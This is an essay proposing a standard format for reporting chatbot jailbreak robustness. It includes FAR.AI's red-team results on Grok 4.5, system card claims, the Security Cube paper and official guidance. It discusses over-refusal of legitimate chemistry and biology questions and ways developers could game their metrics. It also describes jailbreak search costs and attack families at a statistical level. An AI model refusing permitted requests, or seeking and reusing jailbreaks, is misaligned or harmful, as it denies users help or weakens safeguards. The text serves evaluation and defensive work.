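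If a developer counts only benign requests in its false refusal rate, it can lower that rate by reclassifying a type of benign request as high-risk, without making the chatbot any more helpful. Readers would be able to see the change if the report gave separate refusal rates for benign and high-risk requests.

### A short version for headlines

Few people will read all twelve fields, so developers also need a claim short enough for an announcement. It should name the product, the harm domain, the testers and the date. It should also give the success rate of the best attack, the effort needed to find and reuse that attack, and the false refusal rate.

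The invented company could replace "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" with this claim, in which every number is also invented:

> In November 2026, two outside red-teamers who knew how our filters work spent 80 hours trying to get help with chemical weapons from version 4.2 of our chatbot. Their best attack worked on 40 of 100 requests. It took 30 hours to find, and a beginner can reuse it in ten minutes. The most successful of 20 published templates worked on 12 of the requests on the first try and on 31 within ten tries. The chatbot refused 2% of legitimate chemistry questions.

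Both claims could be true of the same chatbot. If the 20 templates together succeeded in 100 of 2,000 single tries, the company blocked 95% of them. But a hospital choosing a chatbot for its pharmacists would learn much more from the longer claim, including how often the chatbot might refuse to answer the pharmacists' questions.

If that is too long, the company could write, "The best known attack succeeds on 40% of chemical weapons requests. It took 30 expert hours to find and takes ten minutes to reuse. The defense refuses 2% of legitimate chemistry questions." Leaving out the reuse time would make the defense look much stronger than it is.

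Some claims are already fairly specific. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new filter applies only to one jailbreak technique, which makes it more accurate than "blocks 99% of jailbreaks". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported the figure. To use it, a reader would also want to know how many cases Anthropic tested, how much they differed from the original attack, and how many more legitimate requests the new filter blocked.

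### Grok 4.5 in this format

FAR.AI publishes enough about its tests to fill in much of the format. These are its results for Grok 4.5, mostly from Timm and colleagues:

| Field | Published result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and safeguards | The developer's own service, high reasoning level, answers of up to 30,000 tokens. No description of the filters. | Partly filled |
| 2. Domain, goals and success | 72 goals in each of five domains. An answer must comply, address the goal and contain enough harmful detail. | Filled |
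| 3. Attack families | Universal jailbreaks: 63 of 1,000 random candidates (95% interval 5–8%) and 385 of 500 expert ones. No success rate for each family. | Partly filled |
| 4. Attempt budgets | 15 of 360 goals broken in ten tries without a jailbreak. No results for repeated tries with one. | Partly filled |
| 5. Adaptivity | Static | Filled |
| 6. Testers | One experienced red-teamer for the expert candidates, and about $3,700 for the random search. No hours. | Partly filled |
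| 7. Cheapest attack | $102 to find, for chemical weapons, with FAR.AI's software. No ratings for time, skill or accounts, and nothing on reuse. | Partly filled |
| 8. Judge error | None for Grok 4.5. For Grok 4.3, the scorers wrongly flagged 3.0% of failures and missed 23.0% of successes. | Empty |
| 9. False refusals | None | Empty |
| 10. Attacks not tested | Attacks that search against the live model, and attacks on AI agents | Filled |
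| 11. Who tested | FAR.AI, a nonprofit, which let the companies check the facts before publication | Filled, except for who paid |
| 12. Date and retest | Week of July 13, 2026. FAR.AI plans updates with each major model release. | Filled |

Only two fields are completely empty, and FAR.AI could complete some of the others without attacking Grok again. It spread the random candidates almost evenly over 23 core strategies, about 43 for each. If it treated each strategy as a family, it could calculate the 23 success rates from data it already has.

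The table gives no interval for the expert's 385 successes because one person chose the 500 candidates deliberately rather than at random. A standard interval would therefore suggest more precision than the result has. Another expert might have gotten 300 or 450 successes.

The field for judge error is empty because nobody has published a check of the scorers on Grok 4.5. The people who checked the scorers labeled responses from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The scorers probably make similar mistakes on Grok 4.5's responses.

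The missing false refusal rate matters most for the models that did best. When Timm and colleagues sent their harmful goals to Claude Fable 5 without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every one in all five domains before the model wrote anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share blocked this way ranged from none of the more openly harmful chemical requests to all of the biological ones. Fable 5's result could mean that its filters are very accurate, or that they block almost anything that mentions a dangerous subject. Testers would have to send it legitimate requests about the same subjects to find out which.

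The August change also makes Fable 5's biology result out of date. Timm and colleagues tested it in mid-July, when its filters still blocked far more biology requests. The new filters may stop jailbreaks just as well, but the July test can't show whether they do. A developer that changes a filter this much should repeat the test for that domain, even if the model keeps the same name.

### What system cards report

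Developers usually publish their jailbreak results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

"Critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. Evaluators set the level by adding up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. They may then raise the level but not lower it. If the card uses "critical" in this sense, its statement would be true even if testers had found a jailbreak one level down, at high severity. A count of jailbreaks at each level would be more informative.

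A jailbreak's level on this scale also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest level. Readers who compare two cards should therefore check whether a lower level reflects a better defense or only better tools elsewhere.

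The 5.1 card also includes results for Mythos 5.1 on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos doesn't have all of Fable's safeguards, so these results don't show how often Fable 5.1 would refuse the same requests.

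A card that Anthropic published in June 2026 covers several of the twelve fields. It gives separate results for harmful requests, benign requests and longer conversations. It also reports tests with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, but these are for prompt injection.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers who tested, what access they had, and how much computation OpenAI's own automated search used, which belongs in the sixth field. The number of hours in each of the UK AI Security Institute's rounds of testing would be especially useful, because it would show whether each improvement to the safeguards made the next jailbreak harder to find.

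These results can be hard to find in a long document. The table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, lists separate chapters on cyber, safeguards and agentic safety. Someone who wants to know how well the product resists jailbreaks may have to read all three. A single table of these results at the front of each card would help, and would also make companies easy to compare.

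### Security Cube and official guidance

In a paper published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues propose a reporting scheme called Security Cube, with seven measures for attacks, three for defenses and three for judges. They reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and counted 20 that evaluate attacks only by success rate. In their comparison table, only five of the 28 measure whether a defense keeps the model useful.

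Security Cube covers some things that the twelve fields leave out, including how much a defense slows the model down and how well an attack transfers from one model to another. Aligner, a defense that rewrites answers, added almost 30 seconds, while Circuit Breakers added about a fifth of a second. Developers can use the transfer results to judge whether to worry about a jailbreak for a competitor's product.

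Security Cube also measures how many tokens and how much time an attack takes. Against Llama 3, the attack that used the fewest resources took about 900 tokens and 15 seconds per goal, and succeeded 57.5% of the time. The one that used the most took 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes, and succeeded 97% of the time. These figures would fit in the seventh field, but Security Cube doesn't measure the attacker's skill or inside knowledge.

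Two of its measures could mislead readers. "Attack stability" is the standard deviation of an attack's success rates, and Xu and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a reliable attack. But an attack that fails every time has a standard deviation of zero, so it would look perfectly reliable. They measured usefulness by testing the defended models on tasks such as math and logic, and most defenses had little effect on the scores. A filter that blocks every question about viruses, including harmless ones, would also have little effect on those scores.

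Official guidance focuses more on developers' arguments than on particular numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) recommends that developers take five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to keep assessing them after release, and justify their conclusion. The twelve fields would mostly provide evidence for the third step, and the retest conditions would contribute to the fourth.

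Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, but they publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Similarly, in spoofing tests, FIDO sees the full report and most buyers see only a certificate.

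Neither document sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. That is probably sensible for now, because a limit such as 5% would mean little until developers agreed on the attacks, the attempt budget and the judge. But a regulator will struggle to compare reports in different formats, so it could require every developer to report the same fields long before it sets any limits.

### Cost, disclosure and gaming

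Testers can fill in many of the twelve fields from records they should keep anyway, which partly answers the most practical objection, that the fields are too much work, especially for a small company. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to log the time, the tester, the type of attempt, the expected outcome and the actual outcome of every interaction with the product. A jailbreak tester could use a similar log to calculate the results for each attack family and attempt budget, and to estimate the hours spent.

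Three fields take extra work to fill in. To measure judge error, FAR.AI's team assigned 720 labels to 600 responses, which would take 60 hours at five minutes per label. To measure false refusals, testers might send 1,500 legitimate requests. If the chatbot refused 30 of them, the rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.8%. The effort of reuse may be the hardest to measure, because testers have to recruit people without jailbreaking experience and give them a working jailbreak. A company that can't afford these tests could still write "not measured" in the field, so that readers don't assume a good result.

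A more serious objection is that the report could help attackers. If a company announces that encoded requests are its weakest point, attackers will start there. The seventh field also describes what they need to succeed.

Most readers don't need those details. They need to know that one family of attacks has a 40% success rate against a defense, but not which family it is. The company could call it "family C" in public until it has fixed the weakness, and give the full description to a regulator or an independent evaluator. FAR.AI similarly removed operational details from its public report and offers the complete version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

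This doesn't remove the risk completely. Someone planning an attack can learn from FAR.AI's public results that Grok 4.5 is much easier to break than Claude Fable 5, and target Grok. But FAR.AI found Grok's weaknesses for an average of $58 each, so a determined attacker could find them without the report. Buyers and governments would find that harder, and only they can press the developer to fix the weaknesses. If a weakness is expensive to find and the developer can fix it soon, it makes sense to delay publication until the fix is ready.

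The last objection is that developers will choose attack families that make their defenses look good. The simplest trick is to add weak families, which improves an average but leaves the strongest family at the top of the list. Splitting a strong family into smaller ones doesn't help either, because at least one of them will be as strong as the original.

A developer can hide a successful attack by merging it into a family with unsuccessful ones. Suppose one template succeeds on all 100 goals and nine others never succeed. If the developer groups all ten as "role-play attacks", the family has 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 10%. Testers can prevent this by also reporting the success rate of the best single attack in each family, which is 100% here.

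Developers can also train their filters on the families they expect in the test, as the invented company could with its 20 templates. An independent evaluator should therefore choose some of the families after the developer has finished the defense, and keep the exact prompts private. The developer would still know the general types of attack, but a defense built to pass the test is still an improvement if it stops a whole type, including new versions.
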